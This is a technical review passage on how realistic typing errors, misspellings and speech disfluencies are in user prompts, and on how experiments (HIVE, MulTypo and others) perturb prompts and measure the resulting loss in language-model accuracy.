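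Náplava and colleagues turned each collection into a noise profile, a set of probabilities describing how one group of writers errs. They sorted the corrections into eight kinds, including capitals, spelling, word endings and spaces, and estimated how often each occurred. They also measured how much the error rate varied from sentence to sentence. To alter a clean sentence, their program draws an error rate from the measured distribution, then applies the eight kinds of error in the proportions found in the collection. Researchers can raise or lower the overall rate without changing those proportions.

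Researchers tested earlier language systems on text with up to 30% of tokens altered. Performance fell roughly in line with the number of errors, and the mix of error types mattered far less. If that also holds for current models, an unrealistic error rate distorts results more than an unrealistic mix of errors does.

### Speech

Heather Bortfeld and colleagues, in *Disfluency Rates in Conversation* (2001), counted 5.97 disfluencies per 100 words, including fillers, repetitions and restarts, when pairs of people talked through a picture-matching task. Other studies of English conversation give similar figures, and the usual estimate is about six per 100 words.

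Sharon Oviatt reported in 1995 that people who spoke to a simulated computer service were substantially less disfluent than people speaking to each other, and that disfluency rates were higher in longer utterances. Six disfluencies per 100 words is probably too high for a short spoken command, but it may suit someone who thinks aloud while dictating a long request to a coding assistant. Rates from conversation are also a poor guide to prepared talks, since speakers who have planned their words have less reason to stop and search for them.

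All these figures describe speech before any software has processed it. Once a dictation tool removes the fillers or rewrites the request, the disfluency rate in the prompt may be close to zero. No one seems to have measured how many dictated prompts reach a model word for word, so the conversational rate is best treated as an upper estimate.

### What chat logs show

There appears to be no published count of misspellings, abbreviations and sentence fragments per 100 words in either WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, two logs of about a million real conversations each. WildChat, the best-known log of real prompts, contains conversations with ChatGPT. *ShareChat* (2025) explains that its users got free access in return for agreeing to share their logs.

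The closest figure is from *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether simulated users behave like real ones. The researchers ran a rule-based grammar checker over users' messages in 1,000 conversations from the two logs, choosing conversations in which a user spent at least four turns on one task. Real users had an "error rate" of 9.17, with an average of 150 words per conversation. If 9.17 is the number of errors per conversation, they made about 6.1 errors per 100 words. If it is already a rate per 100 words, the figure is 9.2.

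The checker's results for simulated users make the first reading more likely. GPT-5.2, told only to act as a human user, scored 9.91 and wrote 659 words per conversation. That is 1.5 errors per 100 words on the first reading, while the second would mean that a strong language model makes more errors than people do.

Both figures probably overstate true errors, because automatic checkers flag names, code and informal style. In *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts found in programmers' source code, a spelling checker flagged almost 28,000 errors, and removing capitalised words and words with underscores left 16,989. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of these by hand and judged only 33% to 40% to be real. From this they estimated one typo in about every eight prompts. Even if prompts averaged only 20 words, that would be about 0.6 typos per 100 words. But programmers store and reuse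 these prompts, so they have more reason to tidy them than someone typing into a chat window.

Strict counting gives a higher figure. *VicSim* (2025) compared simulated crime reports with real messages sent to a safety dispatcher, and found errors in more than 94% of the real ones. The most common errors were in punctuation, typically a missing full stop at the end. Counting missing full stops as errors will show noise in nearly every chat message, much more than counting only misspelled words.

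WildChat leaves out anyone unwilling to share conversations, and Liu, Yun and colleagues' selection leaves out people who ask one quick question and leave, who may well be the least careful writers. *Real or Robotic?* (Ivey, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) analysed over 100,000 English WildChat conversations, but it reports how closely simulated replies matched real ones on features such as capitalisation and punctuation, not how often users make errors. The evidence is thinnest for abbreviations and fragments. Kim and colleagues' labels for coding requests show that casual, bare requests are common, but not how many words users shorten or leave out.

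### Everyday rates and stress tests

The table sets the measured rates for English side by side.

| Record | What it counts | Errors per 100 words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dhakal and colleagues, desktop | wrong characters left in the text | 5.9 |
| Dhakal and colleagues, desktop | wrong characters typed, including those later fixed | 15.6 |
| Palin and colleagues, phone | wrong characters left in the text | 11.7 |
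| Náplava and colleagues, native-speaking students | all marked errors | 5.2 |
| Náplava and colleagues, learners | all marked errors | 7.3 to 12.9 |
| Bortfeld and colleagues, conversation | disfluencies before any clean-up | 6.0 |
| Liu, Yun and colleagues, chatbot users | grammar-checker flags | 6.1 or 9.2 |

Researchers usually report the percentage of words they alter, which roughly equals errors per 100 words when each altered word gets one error. A rate of 5% is ordinary for a native speaker at a desktop keyboard. A rate of 10% is ordinary for phone users and many second-language writers, although the second-language writers' errors are often grammatical. A rate of 20% is higher than the average for any English group in the table. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) simulates a careless typist with typos in about 20% of words.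 That rate is believable for an individual but too high for a typical user.

Tests with error rates of 30% or more are stress tests. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* uses 10%, 40% and 70%, and only the lowest is an everyday rate. The full Miguel question has 22 words, so these rates give it about two, nine and fifteen typos, while a desktop typist would leave one. Tests at the higher rates can show where a model breaks down, but they give a poor estimate of how much typos worsen the answers users get.

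Hu and colleagues varied the share of words with keyboard errors from 6% to 100%, using two models and three benchmarks. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words had errors, then dropped. Most of the average error rates in the table are below that level, so the accuracy loss averaged over the whole range would mostly reflect prompts that few people send.

Average error rates also hide differences between prompts. If errors occurred independently at 5.9 per 100 words, about half of all 12-word prompts would contain none. Real errors cluster in some prompts, because some people type badly and everyone sometimes hurries. An experiment that gives every prompt the average rate therefore leaves out both the many clean prompts and the few very bad ones. Drawing a separate rate for each sentence, as Náplava and colleagues do, reproduces some of this variation.

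## How a controlled perturbation experiment is set up

To measure how much typos or hesitations reduce a model's performance, an experimenter has to decide which part of the prompt to alter, how many errors to add, and how to tell a real drop from chance. HIVE, a suite of altered prompts by Hu and colleagues, illustrates most of these decisions.

Hu and colleagues tested five open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and phi-4. All five are far weaker than today's leading systems, so the experiment's design is more instructive than the size of the accuracy losses. The six benchmarks cover grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k), Python problems (HumanEval) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and TruthfulQA). The researchers drew 200 questions from each benchmark, or all 164 for HumanEval, and applied seventeen perturbation operators.

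They also applied two controls, moving the question ahead of the facts in the arithmetic problems and reordering the options in the multiple-choice ones. With the clean prompts included, each model received 21,952 prompts per seed. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, which here included the sample of questions. They ran the whole procedure with five seeds on five models, for a total of 548,800 scored answers, in line with the 550,000 they report.

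One experiment used three arithmetic benchmarks to check whether memorisation explained the loss in performance. GSM8K has been public for years, so a model may recall some of its answers, and noise might lower scores only by disrupting that recall. GSM-Symbolic rebuilds the same problems with new names and numbers, while GSM1k consists of newly written problems. Six spoken-style operators lowered scores by an average of 9.0 points on GSM8K, 8.8 on GSM-Symbolic and 7.1 on GSM1k, so memorisation explains at most a small part of the loss.

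Hu and colleagues also kept the settings constant. Every model used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. They switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode in the main runs because the model used all its tokens on thinking and never reached an answer. They saved the spoken versions of each question so that all models received identical text. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), which compares ordinary models with models that read text as images, also gives every model the same altered examples. Otherwise, one model might look more robust only because its typos happened to fall on less important words.

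### Which part of the prompt to alter

A benchmark prompt can contain an instruction, some worked examples, the question and a list of answer options. Hu and colleagues alter only the wording of the question, then add back the original option letters and answer-format instructions. In HumanEval they alter the English description of the program to be written, but not the code around it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, the typo generator MulTypo likewise changes only the benchmark item, because a typo in the instructions could change the task.

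Other researchers alter only the instruction. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) altered requests such as "Translate this from German to English" but not the language names or the text to be translated. Because every item uses the same instruction, one unlucky typo can lower the scores for a whole run. Schmidtová and colleagues therefore generated 20 altered copies of each request at each level of spelling error.

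Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, also altered only instructions, but they used a program to find the edits that lowered accuracy most, which makes theirs an attack test. Neither design reproduces real use, where people usually type the request and the material in one message and make mistakes in both.

Worked examples in the prompt affect how much errors lower a model's score, even when the examples contain no errors. Romanou and colleagues applied typos, spacing errors and other word-level changes to prompts with and without examples. Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.3 points without examples and 2.0 with them, whereas Qwen3 8B lost 1.6 without and 2.2 with. Two studies of the same errors can therefore get different results because only one included examples.

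### What to protect

A protected span is text that an operator may not alter. All the typing operators in HIVE leave numbers unchanged, and Romanou and colleagues keep typos out of equations. MulTypo also protects number words such as "three" and "hundred", along with any word that contains one. Its list presumably includes "one" and "ten", so the rule would also protect "phone" and "often".

Protecting numbers from typos makes the noise less realistic, since people do mistype them. MulTypo protects them anyway so that results reflect typos and not altered quantities. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did not protect numbers, and a typo that hit one was much more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The loss it reports on arithmetic therefore combines trouble reading misspelled words with changes to the problem itself. Estimates of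 how often users get a wrong answer should include mistyped numbers, but tests of how well a model reads typos should count them separately.

### What a rate of 10% means

Researchers define the perturbation rate in different ways:

- Zhu and colleagues choose a share of the words and change one letter in each.
- MulTypo multiplies the rate by the number of words to get a number of typos. It favours longer words and can hit the same word twice.
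- *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) draws the number of typos at random, as if tossing a weighted coin for each token. The rate sets only the average.
- Schmidtová and colleagues give each character its own chance of an error.
- *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a test on legal multiple-choice questions, uses one typo every four, three or two words, which is 25%, 33% or 50%.

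The chance per character gives much higher totals than the others. A five-letter word escapes only if all five letters do, so at 10% per character the probability that it contains an error is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

For a ten-letter word the figure is 65%. Nineteen of the words in the full Miguel question are not numbers, and they contain 71 letters. With the numbers protected, "10%" produces roughly the following:

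| Definition of the rate | Typos | Words altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of words, one letter each (Zhu and colleagues) | 2 | 2 |
| Typos per word, repeats allowed (MulTypo) | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Random draw for each token (*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*) | 2 on average | 2 on average |
| Share of words, three edits each (a setting possible in HIVE) | 6 | 2 |
| Chance per character (Schmidtová and colleagues) | 7 on average | 6 on average |

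The last row slightly overstates what Schmidtová and colleagues' spelling-error program does, because the program skips some of the characters it selects. For each one, it picks a kind of error in the proportions researchers have found in real spelling, and makes no change if that kind cannot apply to the character. In short prompts, the number of errors also varies a lot by chance. In their examples, a 10% chance turned "Translate this from" into "Trranslate ti from" and "to" into "too", altering three of the four ordinary words, while a 40% chance altered only two.

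They describe chances from 0 to 40% per character as natural, with the upper part representing weaker second-language writers and children. But the desktop typists whom Dhakal and colleagues recorded left 1.17 errors per 100 characters. A 10% chance is more than eight times that rate and a 40% chance is about 34 times, before allowing for skipped characters, so most of the range is a stress test.

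The number of edits per word also matters. Hu and colleagues found that making three edits per word in 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as making one edit per word in 50%, although the totals are similar (60 and 50 edits per 100 words). A word with one wrong letter is usually still readable in context, but a word with three may not be. Researchers should therefore report both the share of words edited and the number of edits per word. If they count typos per prompt, as Romanou and colleagues do when testing heavier noise, they should also report the prompt's length, since five typos can ruin a ten-word question but hardly affect a long passage.

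### Putting unlike errors on one scale

Schmidtová and colleagues measured how much each altered prompt differed from the original, because an error rate can't be used to compare a misspelled request with a casual one such as "German version of this pls", which may contain no typos.

Schmidtová and colleagues used two measures of similarity. The first, chrF, counts how many short runs of characters two texts share. "Sheets" and "sehets" share three of their five two-letter runs (he, et, ts) but only one of their four three-letter runs (ets). chrF combines such counts for runs of one to six characters. The second measure uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model assigns to texts, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They sorted the altered prompts into groups by similarity and, for each sentence to be translated, picked one at random from the group so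 that a single odd prompt could not determine the result.

Character overlap ignores meaning. Changing "30 sheets" to "39 sheets" in a question about Miguel alters one character and makes the answer key wrong, while a harmless paraphrase alters dozens. Character overlap also treats different kinds of typos as equal. Hu and colleagues compared typo operators that each changed 15.7% of a question's characters. Replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while transposing or duplicating them lowered scores by 2.4. Their distance measure predicted the drop within each type of error but not between types.

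Embeddings reflect meaning, but high similarity between an original and an altered prompt does not show that the change is harmless. Romanou and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.962, where 1 is the maximum, between their original and altered questions (they left paraphrases out of this check). Yet typos lowered the score of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, by 9.3 points. Agrawal and colleagues found that accuracy tended to fall more when an altered instruction was less similar to the original. The correlation was moderate, at −0.70 for letter edits and −0.55 for replaced words, so similarity accounts for about half the variation in accuracy loss for letter edits and less than a third for replaced words.

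Schmidtová and colleagues rank error types by the correlation between prompt similarity and translation quality. It averages 0.77 for uniformly random typos and 0.49 for realistic spelling errors, and they conclude that the random typos do the most harm. This ranking is flawed because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, while comparing the harm from equal amounts of change requires the line's slope.

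### Controls

A drop in accuracy after adding typos does not show which feature of the typos caused it. HIVE includes one operator that replaces letters at random, an error people don't normally make, and another that substitutes a neighbouring key. Both change the same number of letters, so any difference in accuracy loss comes from which letters appear, and that difference was only about half a point. MulTypo and Schmidtová and colleagues use similar unrealistic controls.

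Typos also lengthen the prompt, since misspelled words break into more tokens. Zhu and colleagues tested whether length alone does the damage by padding clean GSM8K questions with neutral words until they had as many tokens as the misspelled ones. They gave 500 questions to Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Average tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 59 | 69.4% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 66.2% |
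| Neighbouring-key typos | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |

They conclude that broken-up words do the harm and length does not. The table supports this only weakly, because padding lowered the score more than swapped letters did, and the gap between padding and neighbouring-key typos is only ten questions. In this control, neighbouring-key typos lowered the score by 5 points and swapped letters by 1, compared with 18 and 28 in their main experiment, which used the same model, benchmark and nominal rate. The control therefore doesn't examine most of the loss it was meant to explain.

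Hu and colleagues also scored the same clean questions twice. Greedy decoding should give identical answers, but 7.5% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They attribute this to the hardware processing questions in batches and adding numbers in varying order. The resulting rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then change too.

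This 7.5% is the noise floor, the amount of change that occurs with no perturbation, and it equals 15 flips on 200 questions. If each flip is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of √15, or about 3.9 questions (1.9 points). A single run of 200 questions can therefore show a loss of nearly 4 points from rerun noise alone. Averaging over 25 runs cuts the standard deviation to about 0.4 points, which is one reason Hu and colleagues ran so many.

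A final kind of control changes the correct answer. A model that ignores the details of a question would look perfectly robust to noise, so an experimenter also needs a change that should affect the model's answer. Hu and colleagues swap the multiple-choice options around and update the key. Accuracy moved by only 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 0.4 on TruthfulQA, so the models were choosing options by content rather than by letter. This check is fairly gentle because the question stays the same. A stricter one would change Miguel's 30 sheets to 40 and the key from 240 to 320, which would expose a model that was repeating a memorised answer.

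### Counting the answers that flip

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 200 questions in clean form and again with typos:

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right when clean | 138 | 18 |
| Wrong when clean | 6 | 38 |

Accuracy falls from 156 of 200 (78%) to 144 of 200 (72%), a loss of 6 percentage points. With the typos, 18 answers changed from correct to incorrect and 6 changed from incorrect to correct, a net loss of 12 correct answers. The other 176 questions had the same result both times, so they provide no information about the effect of the typos.

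McNemar's test therefore uses only the 24 flips. If typos made no difference, each flip would be as likely to be a fix as a break, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would be 2.3%. Hu and colleagues use the "mid-p" version of the test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, because the ordinary version is slightly too cautious. This lowers the result to 1.5%.

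Comparing matched pairs makes the test much more sensitive. If the 78% and the 72% had come from two separate sets of 200 questions, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Some sets of questions are harder than others, and comparing two versions of the same question removes that source of variation.

The result of one run still depends on which questions and typos the program drew, so Hu and colleagues compute the loss for each seed separately. If the five losses are 6.0, 4.5, 7.0, 3.5 and 5.5 points, the mean is 5.3, and the standard formula for small samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.6 to 7.0. This interval covers variation in the questions drawn and the errors generated, but not differences between models or benchmarks. For HumanEval, it covers only variation in the errors, since every seed uses the same 164 problems.

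Running many tests also produces false positives. Seventeen operators, six benchmarks and five models make 510 comparisons. If none of the operators had any effect, about 25 comparisons would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Hu and colleagues apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the results from least to most likely to arise by chance and sets a much stricter threshold for the first ones. With 510 tests, the strongest result has to fall below 0.05 ÷ 510, or about 0.01%. The invented result above, at 1.5%, would pass the usual threshold as a single test but would not pass after this correction.

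Researchers report accuracy losses either in percentage points or as a share of the original accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues use the relative figure, which they call the performance drop rate. A fall from 78% to 72% is 6 percentage points, or 7.7% of the original accuracy. A weaker model that falls from 40% to 34% also loses 6 points, but that is 15% of its accuracy. The choice of unit can therefore change which model looks more robust, and it can exaggerate differences between studies. Hu and colleagues' average loss for the six spoken-style operators is 6.2 percentage points, or 9.7% in relative terms.

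### Hard questions or unstable answers

An accuracy loss reflects only the net effect, so a model whose answers flip often in both directions can show no loss at all. Romanou and colleagues measure this instability directly. They give a model every version of every question, score each answer 1 or 0, and split the variance of the scores in two. In this invented example, a model answers four questions in four versions:

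| Question | Clean | Typos | Extra spaces | Split words | Share right | Variance within the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Question A is easy and D is hard, whatever the wording, while B and C depend on the version. The variance of the "share right" column is 0.137 and represents the difficulty of the questions. The average of the last column is 0.109 and represents sensitivity to the version. The two add up to the variance of all sixteen scores:

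0.137 + 0.109 = 0.246

Sensitivity accounts for 44% of the total (0.109 ÷ 0.246). Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. To calculate it for a model, they add up each kind of variance across benchmarks before dividing. They found scores of roughly 50% for most of the open-weight models and above 25% for Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.

These scores cover personas and prompt padding as well as user error. The method assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so any variation between reruns counts as sensitivity. That assumption is safer for the open-weight models than for the commercial ones, because Romanou and colleagues read the open-weight models' answers from the probabilities assigned to each option but queried the commercial models over the internet.

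If 7.5% of answers changed between identical runs, as in Hu and colleagues' noise floor, rerun noise would add 0.0375 to the variance within questions. At 75% accuracy the total variance is 0.1875, so noise alone would produce a brittleness score of 20%. A one-letter answer probably flips less often than a long worked solution, so the true contribution is likely to be smaller. Asking each clean question several times would measure that contribution.

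Romanou and colleagues also calculate the score for each benchmark. Sensitivity accounts for more than half the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They suggest that models have reached similar levels of competence on these tests, so they differ mainly in robustness. The GPQA result may also be due to guessing, because a small change in wording can easily change a model's answer when it does not know the correct one.

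## Generating typing and spelling errors

Adding typos to a clean prompt requires choosing which words and letters to alter and how to alter them. The simplest programs make these choices at random. Others imitate keyboard slips or the mistakes of people who don't know the spelling, and some researchers ask a language model to write the errors. Programs also differ in how many errors they add by default, and this can affect the measured drop in performance more than the realism of the errors does.

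### Random letters

*Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023) illustrates random edits at three levels, starting from the question "what is the meaning of veronica in english?"

| Level | Altered question |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh? |
| 20% | what ss the mdaniiw of ueronica inu edgyish? |
| 33% | wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english? |

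The percentages appear to count characters. The 20% version has eight wrong or added letters in a 43-character question. That is one error per word and about 16 times the rate Dhakal and colleagues found in finished desktop typing. A reader who sees only "20%" would probably expect much milder noise.

Edits like these came from research on adversarial attacks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) reports that earlier attacks had used almost all of its character edits, but only one, a misspelling edit in the test suite CheckList, had been used to test ordinary noise.

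Schmidtová and colleagues built a random generator as a control for their more realistic ones. Every character has the same chance of an error, which is equally likely to be a swap of two letters, a dropped letter, a doubled letter or a hit on a neighbouring key. Above a 46% chance of error per character, people could hardly read the instruction, but the models often translated the text anyway. Llama 3.1 8B treated one garbled instruction as a cipher and tried to decode it. The language names and the text to be translated were intact, so a model could infer the task from them. A test that garbles only a short instruction can therefore understate how much the same errors would hurt a prompt where every word carries information.

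Romanou and colleagues used a typo function from AugLy, an open-source library for altering data, with a 50% chance of a typo for each word and 50% for each character. A prompt with typos in half its words has at least eight times as many errors as desktop typists leave, so the losses of 4.3 points for Claude 4.5 Opus and 9.3 for GPT-5 probably overstate the effect of ordinary typing errors. Open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters lost between 7.1 and 9.3 points on prompts without worked examples. Adding examples reduced the loss for some models, but Qwen3 32B lost 18.3 points with them and 7.5 without.

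### MulTypo step by step

MulTypo, the generator introduced in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, imitates someone typing with ten fingers on a physical keyboard. It uses the standard layout for each language, so a slip from "t" can produce "y" on an English keyboard but "z" on a German one. Here is how it would alter the nine-word question "How many sheets does he use in 4 weeks?" at a rate of 40%.

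1. The program multiplies the rate by the number of words and rounds the result. Here 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so it will add four typos.
2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. It skips numbers and one-letter words, which rules out "4". The table gives the chances for the first typo.

| Word | Letters | Square root | Chance of the first typo |
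| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How | 3 | 1.73 | 11.6% |
| many | 4 | 2.00 | 13.4% |
| sheets | 6 | 2.45 | 16.4% |
| does | 4 | 2.00 | 13.4% |
| he | 2 | 1.41 | 9.4% |
| use | 3 | 1.73 | 11.6% |
| in | 2 | 1.41 | 9.4% |
| weeks | 5 | 2.24 | 14.9% |

3. It picks a position within the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, so the program never chooses it. The second has 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between. If the program has chosen "sheets", the weights from "h" to the final "s" are 0.1, 0.125, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.2. They add up to 0.75, so the "t" has a chance of 0.175 ÷ 0.75, or 23%.
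4. It picks one of four operations. Replacement, deletion and transposition each have a probability of 28.25%, and insertion has 15.25%, because Baba and Suzuki found insertions less common. Replacement uses the key directly to the left or right in the same row, which would turn "sheets" into "sheers" or "sheeys". Deletion would give "shees". Insertion adds an extra letter after the intended one, as in "sheetrs".
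5. It checks that the edit is possible and has changed the word, and otherwise tries another operation. Transposition is possible only if different hands type the two letters. In "sheets" the left hand types everything but the "h", and since the program never picks the first letter, the only two letters it can swap are "h" and "e". That gives "sehets", the slip in the Miguel question.
6. It halves the weight of the word it has just altered and goes back to step 2. The weight of "sheets" falls from 2.45 to 1.22, so its chance of receiving the second typo is 9%.

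Halving makes it less likely that several typos fall in the same word, but doesn't prevent it. The four typos fall in four different words only about 60% of the time. Otherwise, the question has three or fewer misspelled words. A MulTypo rate of 40% therefore means 40 typos per 100 words, and the share of misspelled words is usually a little below 40%.

Unlike HIVE, MulTypo includes dropped letters. It can also create real words by accident, such as "sheers", which would pass a spelling checker.

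### What MulTypo's typos cost

MulTypo's developers tested 18 open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used three sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tests covered five tasks in up to twelve languages, with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Each prompt included three worked examples with typos at the same rate, but their answers stayed correct.

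Losses varied by task. Qwen's average score across languages and instruction-tuned models fell from just over 50 to about 45 on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, at an error rate of 10%. Its average on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in several languages, fell from around 40 to around 27 at a rate of 70%. Its average on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, barely changed at 10%. The developers conclude that tasks with several steps of reasoning are more fragile than classification.

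They also compared MulTypo with a simpler generator that uses the same four operations but ignores the keyboard layout. The table gives scores for one model, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | MulTypo 10% | MulTypo 40% | MulTypo 70% | Ignoring layout 10% | Ignoring layout 40% | Ignoring layout 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
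| Inference (XNLI) | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 |
| Reading (Belebele) | 76.6 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 74.8 | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Knowledge (MMMLU) | 43.4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 35.7 | 33.2 | 30.6 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Translation (Flores200) | 35.4 | 31.4 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 30.2 | 24.2 |

These scores only partly support the idea that classification is robust. From the lowest MulTypo rate to the highest, the maths score fell by 15 points and the inference score by 12.6. The inference task has three possible answers, so a model that guesses gets 33%. Gemma's lead over guessing fell from 22.5 points to 9.9, a loss of more than half. Guessing doesn't provide a similar baseline in maths, where a model has to produce the number itself, so raw losses make multiple-choice tasks look more robust than they are.

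The generators differ most in maths, where the simpler one cut Gemma's score to 12 at the highest typo rate and MulTypo left it at 38.8. MulTypo's developers suggest that models cope better with typos that follow the keyboard layout because their training text contained similar ones. However, Hu and colleagues found a difference of only half a point between typos using neighbouring keys and typos using random letters, so the choice of letter alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 27 points. The simpler generator also swaps letters typed by the same hand, and if it edits numbers, it changes the sums.

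The table below shows how much of its average score each family lost at a rate of 10%, over all tasks, in the eight languages with enough test sets.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
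| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

The MulTypo paper describes English as consistently among the most robust languages. That holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen's performance fell more in English than in German, French, Russian or Arabic. Hindi fared badly in all three model families. Gemma's English scores rose with typos, probably by chance, since typos are unlikely to help and the experiments used the software's default sampling settings, which can give different answers to the same prompt. Differences of two or three percent between languages therefore mean little. In translation, too, typos in an English source text did less harm than typos in text to be translated into English, especially from a language with little training data.

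In two of the model families, larger models lost a smaller share of their score. At a typo rate of 10%, the loss fell from 9.9% for the smallest Gemma to 3.7% for the largest, and from 9.5% to 4.3% for OLMo. Qwen showed no clear trend, with losses of 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. Instruction tuning raised scores on clean prompts but often did not reduce the drop. For example, Gemma's instruction-tuned models fell from around 48 to 33 on MGSM at a typo rate of 40%. Changing the number of worked examples between none and five barely changed the drop, perhaps because the examples also contained typos.

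The MulTypo paper also tested three sizes of Qwen3 on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, using 60 problems in each of five languages. Accuracy again fell as the typo rate rose, and it fell most at high rates in Russian and Bengali. Each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, so this is weak evidence about the size of the loss.

### HIVE's six keyboard errors

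MulTypo mixes several kinds of error in one prompt. In HIVE, Hu and colleagues tested each kind separately so that they could compare the effects on accuracy. Their program chooses a fixed share of the words and makes a fixed number of edits in each. The examples come from the Miguel question. The average change is relative, so −5.0% means that accuracy, averaged over the six benchmarks, fell to 95% of its value on clean prompts.

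| Operator | Slip it imitates | Example | Average change | Range over six benchmarks (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random letter | none (control) | pazer | −5.9% | −5.1 to −1.8 |
| Neighbouring key | a finger lands one key off | paoer | −5.0% | −4.2 to −1.4 |
| Swapped letters | two fingers move out of order | sehets | −2.8% | −2.8 to −1.1 |
| Extra neighbouring key | a thumb presses two keys at once | pasd | −2.1% | −3.0 to +0.4 |
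| Repeated key | a finger holds a key too long | papper | −1.4% | −2.0 to +0.1 |
| Missed space | the space bar fails to register | aweek | −0.9% | −1.3 to +0.3 |

The four errors that reduce accuracy least keep all the original letters, while the two that reduce it most replace letters. Missed spaces may not reduce accuracy, since it rose slightly on two of the six benchmarks. A study that spreads its typos evenly over these operators would report an average loss of 3.0%, but one that uses only neighbouring keys would report 5.0%, even though both could describe their perturbation as "keyboard typos".

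Hu and colleagues found that neighbouring-key errors lowered HumanEval scores by 1.5 points, less than half the loss on grade-school maths. They altered only the English description and left the code intact. Romanou and colleagues applied typos, split words and other word-level changes to the same benchmark, and Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied the errors into their programs, writing variable names such as "numbe r", and the programs then failed to run. This result reflects a risk for users who paste damaged code, but it is weak evidence of how typos in the task description affect performance.

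When Hu and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words in steps, accuracy stayed flat up to about 12%, or two to three words in a 22-word question. When every word contained an error, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 30.5 and 39.7 points in the two worst cases they report. Putting several edits into the same word did more harm than spreading them over many words.

Typing errors appear to do more harm in MulTypo than in HIVE, as several MulTypo scores fell noticeably at an error rate of 10%. Most of the large drops were in languages other than English, though. English scores changed by between +2.0% and −5.6% at that rate, so the two studies agree fairly well for English. Applying HIVE's English results to Hindi or Bengali would be risky, because the MulTypo models lost 6% to 18% in those languages at a rate that HIVE's results suggest is nearly harmless.

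Romanou and colleagues added more and more typos to each prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, and accuracy fell more or less steadily, with no clear flat stretch. They counted typos per prompt and used different benchmarks from HIVE, so the two curves can't be compared directly, but the result is a reason not to treat 12% as a general threshold.

### Misspellings by people who don't know the word

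Keyboard generators produce competence misspellings only by accident. The easiest way to produce them is to use a list. Wikipedia's list of common misspellings gives the correct word for each wrong spelling. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper on the HELM test suite, inverted this list to make a dictionary that gives the known misspellings of each correct word. The program goes through the prompt word by word and, with a set probability, replaces each word found in the dictionary with one of its misspellings, chosen at random.

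The method's main strength is that people really made these errors, but it can alter only the words on the list. If a tenth of a prompt's words are on the list and the probability is 50%, about 5% of the words change. A short question in everyday vocabulary may contain no listed word and so stay unchanged at any setting. The program also decides separately for each occurrence, so it may misspell the first "receive" in a prompt and leave the second intact, which a writer who doesn't know the spelling would not do.

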